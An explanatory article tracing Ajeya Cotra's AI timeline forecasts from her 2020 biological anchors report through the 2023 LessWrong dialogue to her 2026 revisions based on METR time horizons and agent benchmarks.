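# Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines since 2022

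## What had Cotra forecast by 2022, and in what terms?

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach certain levels of ability. She is best known for a long draft report she wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaking organisation that needed a view on how soon advanced AI might arrive. She also worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants and wrote for the blog Planned Obsolescence. By early 2026 she was at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

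An AI timeline is one person's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The median doesn't show how likely much earlier or later dates are. Cotra's 2020 model had a median of 2052, with a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2031 and about a 20% chance that it would not arrive before 2100. A funder deciding whether to act now would care more about the 10% chance than the median.

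The date also depends on the milestone. Cotra's was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, she quantified this as economic growth ten times faster, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, summarising her work in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, focused on AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. Neither definition requires AI to match people at everything, and Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable overall than a person. Someone forecasting AI that beats humans at every task will therefore give a later date than she does, even if the two agree on the pace of progress.

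### The 2020 report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) for a transformative model. She used that date as a proxy for when TAI would arrive. She told Filan that it could be too late, because several specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, or too early, because developers might have the chips but lack the data.

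Cotra's estimate starts from the brain, which she took to perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a central figure from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The figure comes from multiplying the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by roughly one firing a second and one to ten operations per firing. She then assumed a transformative model would use ten times as many, or 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The model could need less compute because it doesn't have to do everything a brain does, but human engineers tend to build less efficiently than evolution. Her example was the camera, which is bulkier than the eye and has lower resolution.

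That is the cost of running the model. Training costs far more, and for her main scenarios she estimated it with a formula:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, which she estimated at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K·P^α is the number of separate rounds of feedback that a network of that size needs. She put α at about 0.8, based largely on experiments with language models.

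H, the horizon length, is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before the developer can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its H is about one second. Cotra guessed that H would be at most a few minutes for a model that handles customer service calls. If a model had to act for a year before anyone could score it, H would be about 30 million seconds. Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, training that model would take 30 million times as much compute as training the next-word predictor.

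Cotra argued that training might have to be this slow because a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection tuned over generations lasting years. Her main candidate was the ability to learn new skills efficiently. To train a model to do this, a developer might have to run it through many episodes, each as long as a person takes to learn a skill. This possibility raised her median for H to several subjective hours. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

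In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project credits her with the first discussion of horizons it could find in the literature. Horizon length is easy to confuse with METR's later "time horizon", which is the length of task that a finished model completes half the time.

Since nobody knew which comparison with the brain was the right one, Cotra used six and weighted them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, laid them out in a 2022 guide to the report:

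| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
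| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Cotra gave little weight to the two extreme anchors, evolution and lifetime, which both look odd. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that systems on the scale of AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative, which was clearly not the case.

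GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The medium-horizon estimate is some 300 billion times larger, so the forecast depended heavily on how fast that gap would close. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise sharply until 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends would multiply the effective compute a developer could buy by about 2.5 each year after 2025.

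Cotra compared that growth with the weighted anchors and estimated about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

### The August 2022 update

Two years later Cotra published new probabilities for TAI: about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, a median of about 2040, and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036. Going from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, which she said meant that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

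Cotra attributed most of the change to thinking and conversation, and less of it to events. The largest factor was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to do most of the research and engineering behind better AI. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten more years, for example, AI that sped up the work tenfold would cut that to one. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. So part of the ten-year shift in her median reflects a change in what she thought transformative AI required, rather than AI improving faster than she had expected.

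One critic replied that researchers' labour was not the main constraint. The critic argued that the benchmark gains that had surprised forecasters came mostly from fairly standard techniques and a lot of computing power, and that automated researchers would still have to wait for chips. Cotra's argument depends on labour being a large part of the bottleneck, and in 2022 she had little direct evidence that it was.

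The lower bar also changed her view of horizon length. If the first transformative systems mainly write code and run machine-learning experiments, they don't need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. They can train on the enormous amount of existing code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, which is rarely true of a biology paper. Cotra no longer thought efficient learning was necessary for the first step, though she had seen no good evidence that it could be trained with little compute, and she returned to the question in a November 2023 dialogue. She now gave real weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly brain size would be enough, with H at about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon scenario.

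Her other reasons were smaller. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters had predicted. She expected profitable products to draw more money into research than her trend lines implied, and early AI tools to speed that research up. She had also made a mistake about chips, which in 2020 provided nearly ten times as much computation per dollar as she had assumed. That correction equals about two and a half years of growth at 2.5 times a year.

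Cotra also had reasons to expect TAI later. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters, faster than she had assumed. She had set the size of her model by reference to the brain, so the finding meant that training it would take more data and cost more. Several readers found this strange, since a better training recipe ought to make progress cheaper, as it does if one extrapolates from the performance of existing models. Cotra was also surprised that language models had produced so few valuable products, such as assistants that write emails or coding tools that people were excited about. She still did not expect a sudden jump from the discovery of some deep core of intelligence, and still thought it unlikely (about 15%) that TAI would cost less than $10 billion to train.

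She acknowledged biases in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier judgement look bad, which tempted her to change her forecast too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short.

Cotra's numbers were rough, and readers questioned some of them. She had mentioned in passing a 10% chance of TAI by about 2026, which left only five percentage points for the four years to 2030. She conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit high and that 2027 or 2028 might fit better. Others asked why the chance per year fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. She explained that developers could increase training spending quickly while it was low, but if TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars and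 would struggle to keep multiplying that amount.

### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the 2020 model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices. She had made a small error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes training about four times as efficient, and the second about 240 times. Her main source had found that the compute needed for an old and fairly easy image-recognition task halved every 16 months, and she had assumed a slower rate to be cautious. She had also said that she had studied this part of the model least. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which reran a successor to her model with Epoch AI's data, shows that these trends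 combined to increase effective compute about 12-fold a year, while the successor had assumed 2.5-fold. Alexander reports that, with figures like these, the successor model predicts human-level AI around 2030.

None of the reasons Cotra gave in 2022 was a direct increase in that rate, though one reader asked her at the time whether efficiency was now doubling every year.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, disputes Alexander's verdict that one bad input spoiled a good model. It holds that the hard part was always the compute that human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong too. Alexander raised a related concern a little later in *Open Thread 422*. A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, had pointed out that Cotra judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 300 times worse than the brain partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines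 and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are little evidence of where algorithms stood in 2020. Alexander did not retract anything, but he asked whether everyone had just missed this.

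## What did she say in the November 2023 dialogue, and on what grounds?

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought Cotra together with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI for a three-hour written debate. All three forecasters had already spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines, but their timelines still differed by decades.

In *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, so that the participants would all be forecasting the same thing. He took this milestone from a slide deck Cotra had shared. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036 or 2037) and Erdil's was 40 (the mid-2060s). The milestone concerns what AI can do, so it could be reached well before employers replaced anyone.

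Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy. The graph captions in *AI Timelines* give Erdil's median as 2177. He generally distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, and the three soon returned to discussing remote jobs.

Cotra's 2036 or 2037 is three or four years earlier than the median of about 2040 she had given in 2022, but the dates are for different milestones. The 2040 date was for transformative AI, for which she had by then lowered the bar to AI that does most AI research. Such a system might still be bad at accounting, which suggests that the remote-jobs milestone is harder and should come later. Habryka guessed that for most people it was further off than whatever they meant by their "timelines". If that was true of Cotra, her timelines had shortened by more than three or four years. On the other hand, the remote-jobs milestone requires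 no effect on the economy, which would make it easier. She gave no new date for transformative AI in the dialogue, so these two dates don't show how much her timelines changed.

### What she had changed her mind about

Kokotajlo began with two objections to Cotra's 2020 model. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he doubted that most of the training would need long horizons. He thought developers could train mainly on short tasks and add a few long ones as a "cherry on top". His example was 100 trillion rounds of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about 12 days. If each prediction takes a second, the two parts use the same amount of data, so the long tasks only double the training compute. In Cotra's formula, an average horizon of a million seconds would multiply the compute by a million.

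She replied that she now agreed with both points. In 2019 and 2020 she had seen language models plus engineering as one of several routes to transformative AI. Another was an expensive stage of training in which the model would learn how to learn. By 2023 language models plus "tinkering" had become her default, and she called this the biggest adjustment in her updated timelines. She thought the useful question about training compute was now how many more half-steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 would be needed to reach transformative AI.

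This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought her biggest adjustment came from a model by her colleague Tom Davidson, in which AI speeds up AI research well before it can do all of that research. Cotra said the two updates were "entangled" because once she took automated AI research as the event to forecast, efficient learning and long-horizon training mattered less. Both updates depend on AI research being automated first and on the rest following quickly, so they are not independent evidence for earlier dates.

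In April 2023, Cotra had described how this might begin in *AIs accelerating AI research*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog she wrote with the journalist Kelsey Piper. She expected a gradual handover, in which researchers would delegate what they could to the current models, use them to help build better models, and then delegate more to those. In older accounts of an "intelligence explosion", by contrast, people do all the research until a single superhuman system takes over. Her evidence that the handover had started was anecdotal. Several researchers had told her that language models made them more productive, and one had put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down.

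A gradual start could still lead to a very fast finish. In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra and Piper summarise another of their posts, writing that once a lab can fully replace its employees with AI, it could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and perhaps develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

### Why not four years?

Cotra now agreed with Kokotajlo about how advanced AI would arrive, but her median was more than three times as far away, partly because of what language models were still bad at.

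One weakness was in-context learning, which means learning something new from the prompt, without further training. Cotra had never been impressed by GPT-3's in-context learning. Given a few English sentences with French translations, GPT-3 would translate the next sentence, but it had already learned both languages in training, and the prompt only showed it that the task was translation. GPT-4 was much better and could learn some new games from an explanation. Even so, she thought its in-context learning was well below human level, while many of its other skills, including parts of coding, were above human level. She suspected that weak in-context learning was why experimental AI agents had "fallen over" on jobs such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

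This stemmed from a larger gap in transfer, the ability to use skills learned in one kind of task on a very different kind. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies and build rockets. Language models generalised further than sceptics had expected in 2020, but not nearly as far as human brains do. Cotra didn't think the gap would prevent transformative AI, because models learn a great deal about every profession in training, and developers can have them write down lessons and look them up later. But she thought these workarounds would need either bigger models or more engineering than Kokotajlo allowed for.

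Her argument about robustness was similar. She said language models behaved erratically on very strange inputs or inputs designed to make them fail, and compared this with self-driving cars. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or hostile situations, and dealing with those had taken larger vision systems and a lot of work on the cars. Kokotajlo answered that AI agents didn't have to avoid every error as long as they noticed and recovered from enough of them. Cotra agreed, and said the question was whether getting agents to that point would take more than four years.

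She also pointed out that a forecast as short as four years leaves little room for good surprises, so doubt about in-context learning, robustness or the behaviour of companies mostly pushes the date later. One could say the same of a 20-year forecast, and she didn't consider that unreasonable, but history has many more examples of big changes to society taking 20 years than taking four.

Kokotajlo found the abstract case about learning plausible, but less persuasive when he thought about AI research in particular. GPT-4 already coded well, and he didn't believe that ten years and a 10,000-fold increase in training compute separated it from a system that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. The 10,000-fold figure sounded about right to Cotra because it was less than two full GPT generations, and because since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how readily impressive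 abilities in the lab would turn into economic value.

That record was among her main reasons for caution. The products of 2023 were roughly what she had pictured for 2021. Benchmark scores, however, had risen faster than forecasters expected, as she described that August in the Planned Obsolescence post *Language models surprised us*. In 2021 a group of skilled forecasters had predicted that the best model would solve about 13% of a set of competition maths problems by June 2022, and it solved 50%. On a broad multiple-choice exam they predicted 57%, and the result was 68%. Anyone forecasting when AI will replace remote workers has to decide whether products or benchmarks are the better guide.

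Much of the difference between a model that scores well on tests and a product is what Cotra called schlep, the tedious engineering needed to make a capable model work in practice. Planned Obsolescence's *Scale, schlep, and systems*, published a month before the dialogue, treats schlep mainly as a source of progress. Prompting a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users with much the same underlying technology as InstructGPT, which few people outside research had used. Cotra expected major economic change over the next decade even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4. In the dialogue, she treated schlep as a reason to expect delay, because people still had to do that engineering.

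Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong about this. He had assumed that at least one lab would energetically pursue the fastest route to advanced AI, and none had. But he thought this showed that products take time to develop, and that Cotra shouldn't conclude the models lacked the ability. A lab could use an automated engineer internally long before the public had a polished version, and by then AI could do much of the remaining tedious work. He thought all this caused a delay of a few years at most.

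Habryka then asked how much extra engineers would help if the real constraint was chips, much as one critic had asked after Cotra's 2022 update. Kokotajlo thought automated engineers could make OpenAI's work on algorithms about ten times faster, but would not speed up the supply of chips. Cotra agreed that engineering mattered a lot. Each new model had required many small improvements, such as handling long texts with less computation and training across many chips without wasting their capacity. But she thought a system that looked like an OpenAI engineer would give much less than a tenfold speed-up at first, because labs would need time to improve it and reorganise their work around it. Both were guessing, since nobody had measured such a speed-up in 2023.

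The three were closer on the existing pace of algorithmic progress. Erdil estimated that better algorithms were doubling effective compute every year, and Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed. That was much faster than Cotra had assumed in her 2020 report, but slower than the rate Alexander later gave.

Spending was another reason for the gap. In 2023 developers could still scale up quickly by buying more of the chips already for sale, a situation known as a compute overhang, and Cotra expected them to do so. In her August post she had predicted that the largest training run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025, whereas the experts and forecasters in a recent tournament expected only $100 million to $180 million in 2030. In the dialogue she expected tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI would reach the remote-jobs milestone by then. She thought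 growth would slow after that, because adding compute would require building data centres, chip factories and the machines for those factories.

This helps explain why Kokotajlo's and Cotra's medians were nine years apart even though they agreed on so much. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the overhang would be enough, while Cotra thought it probably wouldn't be. She expected slower growth after the overhang ended, so the probability she assigned to that period was spread over many years. A modestly lower estimate of the compute required would have made her median much earlier.

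She told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense but left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. He replied that people underestimate delays when they forecast by imagining a series of steps, but that this is no reason to add time when extrapolating a trend. Nobody, he said, looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halves the slope to allow for delays. He could easily imagine advanced AI in 2025, so he had allowed for delays by doubling the wait and saying 2027. He was willing to add a few more years, but not 15.

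His argument works for the trends themselves but is weaker for the step from a trend to the milestone, because no graph showed how much training compute it would take to build an AI that could replace a remote worker. Cotra's mistakes about products had involved that kind of step. She didn't claim that the evidence settled the matter. She said the gap between her 25% and his 50% amounted to one "bit" of evidence, and that it was hard to argue about anything so small. The gap is a factor of three in odds, or about 1.6 bits.

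### Why not forty?

Erdil accepted much of the framework that Cotra and Kokotajlo shared. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been certain of that, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra's date. But if scaling up compute was not enough, he saw no other clear path to advanced AI, and his dates became very late. He gave a one-in-three chance that the remote-jobs milestone was more than 75 years away, and a one-in-five chance that it was more than 175 years away.

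Cotra thought 50% was too low for such a broad idea. She argued that before the evidence came in, one might have been evenly split between expecting AI to get more interesting as compute grew and expecting it to stay dull until somebody had a deep insight. Recent years, she thought, clearly favoured the first view. She added that forecasters who had reasoned from compute, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, now looked very good. Erdil recalled that in 1988 Moravec had predicted AI comparable to the human brain by about 2010. If it arrived in 2037, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22. Erdil also expected more compute to keep making AI more interesting, even if compute alone would never be enough.

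His deeper worry was about considerations that nobody had thought of. He had once taken the evolution anchor in Cotra's 2020 report as a solid upper limit on the compute required. Later he noticed that evolution on Earth might have been unusually lucky, since only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to do the calculation, and that the anchor didn't correct for this. He worked through the correction and found it unimportant, but he had missed it at first and could easily be missing something else.

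In Erdil's median scenario, training runs would grow to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations within five to ten years and then run into supply limits. AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and a single lab might earn $30 billion a year in ten. AI would be valuable in the way today's tech industry is, without transforming the economy. It would have odd gaps in its abilities, such as GPT-4's reported inability to play tic-tac-toe properly, and it might lose track of what it was doing in a long piece of work or have poor judgement about which research to pursue. People would fix these problems one at a time over decades. When Kokotajlo asked why that would take 30 years after 2030, and not 3 or 300, Erdil said he was mostly reporting the odds at which he would bet.

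Cotra shared more of this picture than one would guess from her median. She leaned slightly towards thinking that human-like transfer would not arrive within the next decade, but she disagreed that AI research needed it. A grizzly bear is good at catching salmon because evolution built in the instinct, and she expected the first AI engineers to be good at coding because of enormous amounts of training on code. Such a system could greatly speed up AI research even if it were as hopeless at learning unfamiliar skills as a grizzly would be at learning to hunt antelope. The faster research would then produce more general systems within a few years.

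She acknowledged that this could leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", so she took Erdil's scenario seriously. She gave about a 15% chance to a world as slow as his or slower and 25% to one as fast as Kokotajlo's or faster, which left about 60% for everything in between.

The three also discussed what evidence might bring their views closer. They considered an AI trained on platform games and point-and-click adventures that became decent at a first-person shooter, a genre it had never seen, after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards the others' views. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't think advanced AI depended on this ability.

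### The scenario exercise

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote out a sequence of events leading to superintelligent AI in late 2026, about a year faster than his median. Each participant then gave a probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, assuming events had followed that sequence up to then.

| Stage in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
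| Start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose agent built from that model | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and lab researchers are reportedly twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
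| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all of one lab's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four stages would have changed Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's odds by broadly similar factors. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, give a fairer comparison than percentages, which make Cotra's shift look far larger than Erdil's. Between the start and stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds rise from 1 to 9, Cotra's from 0.25 to 3, and Erdil's from about 0.06 to 0.43, which are increases by factors of about 9, 12 and 7. Their starting odds were much further apart, with Kokotajlo's 4 times Cotra's and about 16 times Erdil's.

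The numbers are rough because the participants found the stages ambiguous. Cotra asked how the stage 3 model had learned to play video games, since success after training on many similar games would be little evidence of transfer. The participants also hadn't agreed on what counted as AGI. Cotra disliked the term, which suggested to her a system that learns as flexibly as a person. She expected such a system only after AI had begun to transform the world.

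The ambiguity mattered most at stage 5, where Erdil jumped from 30% to 95%. He had assumed that an AI doing "all the work by itself" could run an entire lab, and so would already be AGI. Cotra had read the stage as covering AI research alone, and was surprised that he thought one implied the other. Erdil answered that he might raise his 30% only slightly, or not at all, if the system could automate AI research but not the lab's other work. He didn't expect to see a system like that, whereas Cotra expected it to come first.

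## Which evidence since then moved her, and how have her short-range forecasts done?

In January 2025, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, Cotra commented on Habryka's dialogue that her timelines had become substantially shorter. She was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He thought the dialogue held up well and its main disagreements were still unresolved, but Erdil's expectations already seemed too slow to him. OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion in 2024, and if it kept tripling, it would reach Erdil's ten-year figure of $30 billion in 2026.

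Greenblatt now put his own timelines at the geometric mean of those Cotra and Kokotajlo had given in the dialogue. For the remote-jobs milestone, Cotra had said 13 years and Kokotajlo 4, so the mean is about 7 years, which gives 2031 counting from the dialogue or 2032 counting from the comment. Cotra said her timelines were now close to Greenblatt's, perhaps a little slower. She gave no date and found the milestones fuzzy, so seven years is only a rough guide to her view, but it suggests her estimate had fallen from 13.

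### Faster progress on agent benchmarks

Her main reason was a set of tests she had helped fund. Around the time of the dialogue, she launched a programme to fund benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks with many steps. At the time, agents could do tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up on Wikipedia. The new tasks took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours.

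Cotra expected these benchmarks to saturate in two to three years, meaning that the best systems would score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. She based this on the competition maths problems that had surprised forecasters in 2022, which took about two and a half years to saturate. On that schedule, agents at the end of 2024 would reliably handle moderately difficult half-hour tasks and struggle with anything over an hour. Instead, they could already do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours, and the benchmarks seemed on course to saturate by early 2025, after only 1 to 1.5 years.

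One commenter objected that Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that Cotra had cited, supported the opposite conclusion. In tests by government AI safety institutes, the models had failed all ten attempts at almost every puzzle that took people more than 40 minutes. Another commenter replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that an ordinary specialist might need hours. The first commenter doubted this, and neither had timings for ordinary specialists.

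Cotra's later review of her forecasts for 2025, on Planned Obsolescence, suggests that progress on Cybench was closer to her original two-year forecast than to the doubled pace that had persuaded her. Cybench had not saturated by early 2025. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic had reproduced. The best systems had also beaten a strong reference solution on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems.

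The comment came a few weeks after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from that January, cited Cotra as an experienced forecaster who had updated, but couldn't tell how much o3 had contributed. The post's author noted that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for "strong AGI" by only about a year, to mid-2031.

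Cotra also now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood, who knew the theoretical arguments and worked with the latest systems, which she still didn't regularly use in her own work. She trusted AI company employees less. They had the most hands-on experience, but she found them less rigorous about the arguments, and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. In 2022 she had worried that friends who believed in short timelines were influencing her. By 2025 she was choosing some of that influence, so her agreement with Greenblatt is not independent evidence for his view.

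### The missing assistants

The lack of a useful AI personal assistant still pointed towards longer timelines. Cotra had expected that by then she could buy an agent that booked flights, reserved restaurants and shopped for simple goods well enough for her to use it. She thought it would arrive at about the same time as agents that could do half-hour coding tasks, but coding agents had already gone well past that. Programmers were getting real value from AI, but the productivity gains she heard about were between 5% and 30%, and a jump to tenfold within a couple of years seemed aggressive to her.

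Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected working assistants in 2024. Even in 2021 he had thought they would become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence, because a company whose assistant had been popular for two years should be able to build a version that greatly sped up its own research. Cotra saw the absence of assistants as at least some evidence for longer timelines, and thought its strength depended on whether one believed useful consumer products had to come first. She said that if the assistants had arrived along with the faster benchmark progress, her timelines would have matched his.

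Sceptics had told Cotra that AI was too unreliable and risky for people to use widely. She had once dismissed this, but it fitted her own experience, since she still used web search far more than language models. She and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan later discussed a possible cause in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* An AI travel agent has to make mistakes in the real world before its developers can fix them. Collecting those mistakes takes time, and few customers want their own flights booked wrongly. Code is easier, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works.

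Erdil had also shortened his median timeline for the remote-jobs milestone, from 40 years to 30, citing revenue growth in particular. He didn't shorten it further because he thought AI's abilities to stay coherent over long pieces of work and to act independently were improving only at the expected rate.

### Her forecasts for 2025

Cotra's timelines can't be scored for years, but she has also made shorter-range forecasts. On 13 December 2024 she answered a survey by the forecasting group Sage about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, and she published her results in January 2026.

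She was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. A week after her forecast, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from about 2% to 24%. She did well on questions about OpenAI's categories of dangerous capability, and somewhat overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

Her worst miss was on revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined total of about $17 billion a year, measured as December's revenue times 12, but Sage put it at $30.5 billion. This miss and the benchmark results were the opposite of what she saw as her usual errors.

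Part of the miss may have come from a bad starting figure. Sage had told forecasters that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $4.5 billion, so Cotra was predicting a little less than fourfold growth, while actual growth looked nearly sevenfold. A friend who checked thought the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. In that case revenue grew less than fivefold, and her growth rate would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer. High revenue doesn't show that the assistant she wanted had arrived, since programmers could account for much of it.

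Greenblatt, to whom she deferred, also found progress in 2025 slower than he had thought plausible. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that fully automating AI research before 2028 would now probably need a large breakthrough that broke existing trends.

### METR's time horizon and the 24-hour forecast

Cotra's most closely watched forecast for 2026 uses METR's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR gives a model many tasks, most of them in software, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

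A model with a five-hour horizon should therefore fail about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, while doing better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. This doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or matches a person at those tasks. The person in the comparison is new to the project, and an employee who knows the code might be much faster.

In January 2026 the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings in 2026 would give just over 19 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less by December. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up recently, and chose 24 hours as her median forecast. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

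She allowed for only a modest speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early-2026 update to its measure, puts recent growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At that rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and would have reached about 48 hours by the end of 2026, above her 80th percentile. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error, which had driven the recent gains, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

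### The March revision

Within two months, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. She explained why in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR estimated that only 19 took longer, and often nobody had timed a person doing them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra put little weight on the exact figure of 12 hours, but with ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour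 tasks in December.

Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could build the tasks to measure it. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But those projects had unusually exact specifications, and her guess was for the less exactly specified kind of task in METR's set.

She also argued more generally that longer projects are easier to divide into parts. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work is a little easier to divide, and a month's work often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments. Almost every project that takes years of labour is a collection of smaller ones, much as a school test with 100 questions is 100 half-minute tasks. If this held completely, agents that could consistently do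 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

Cotra doubted that it would hold completely. People working on a project understand it as a whole in ways the written plan doesn't capture, and splitting a six-month project into parts that can be done without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could keep far more detailed records than any human team would bother with. Developers were already experimenting with ways to coordinate teams of agents, and she was unsure how far they would get over the next several months.

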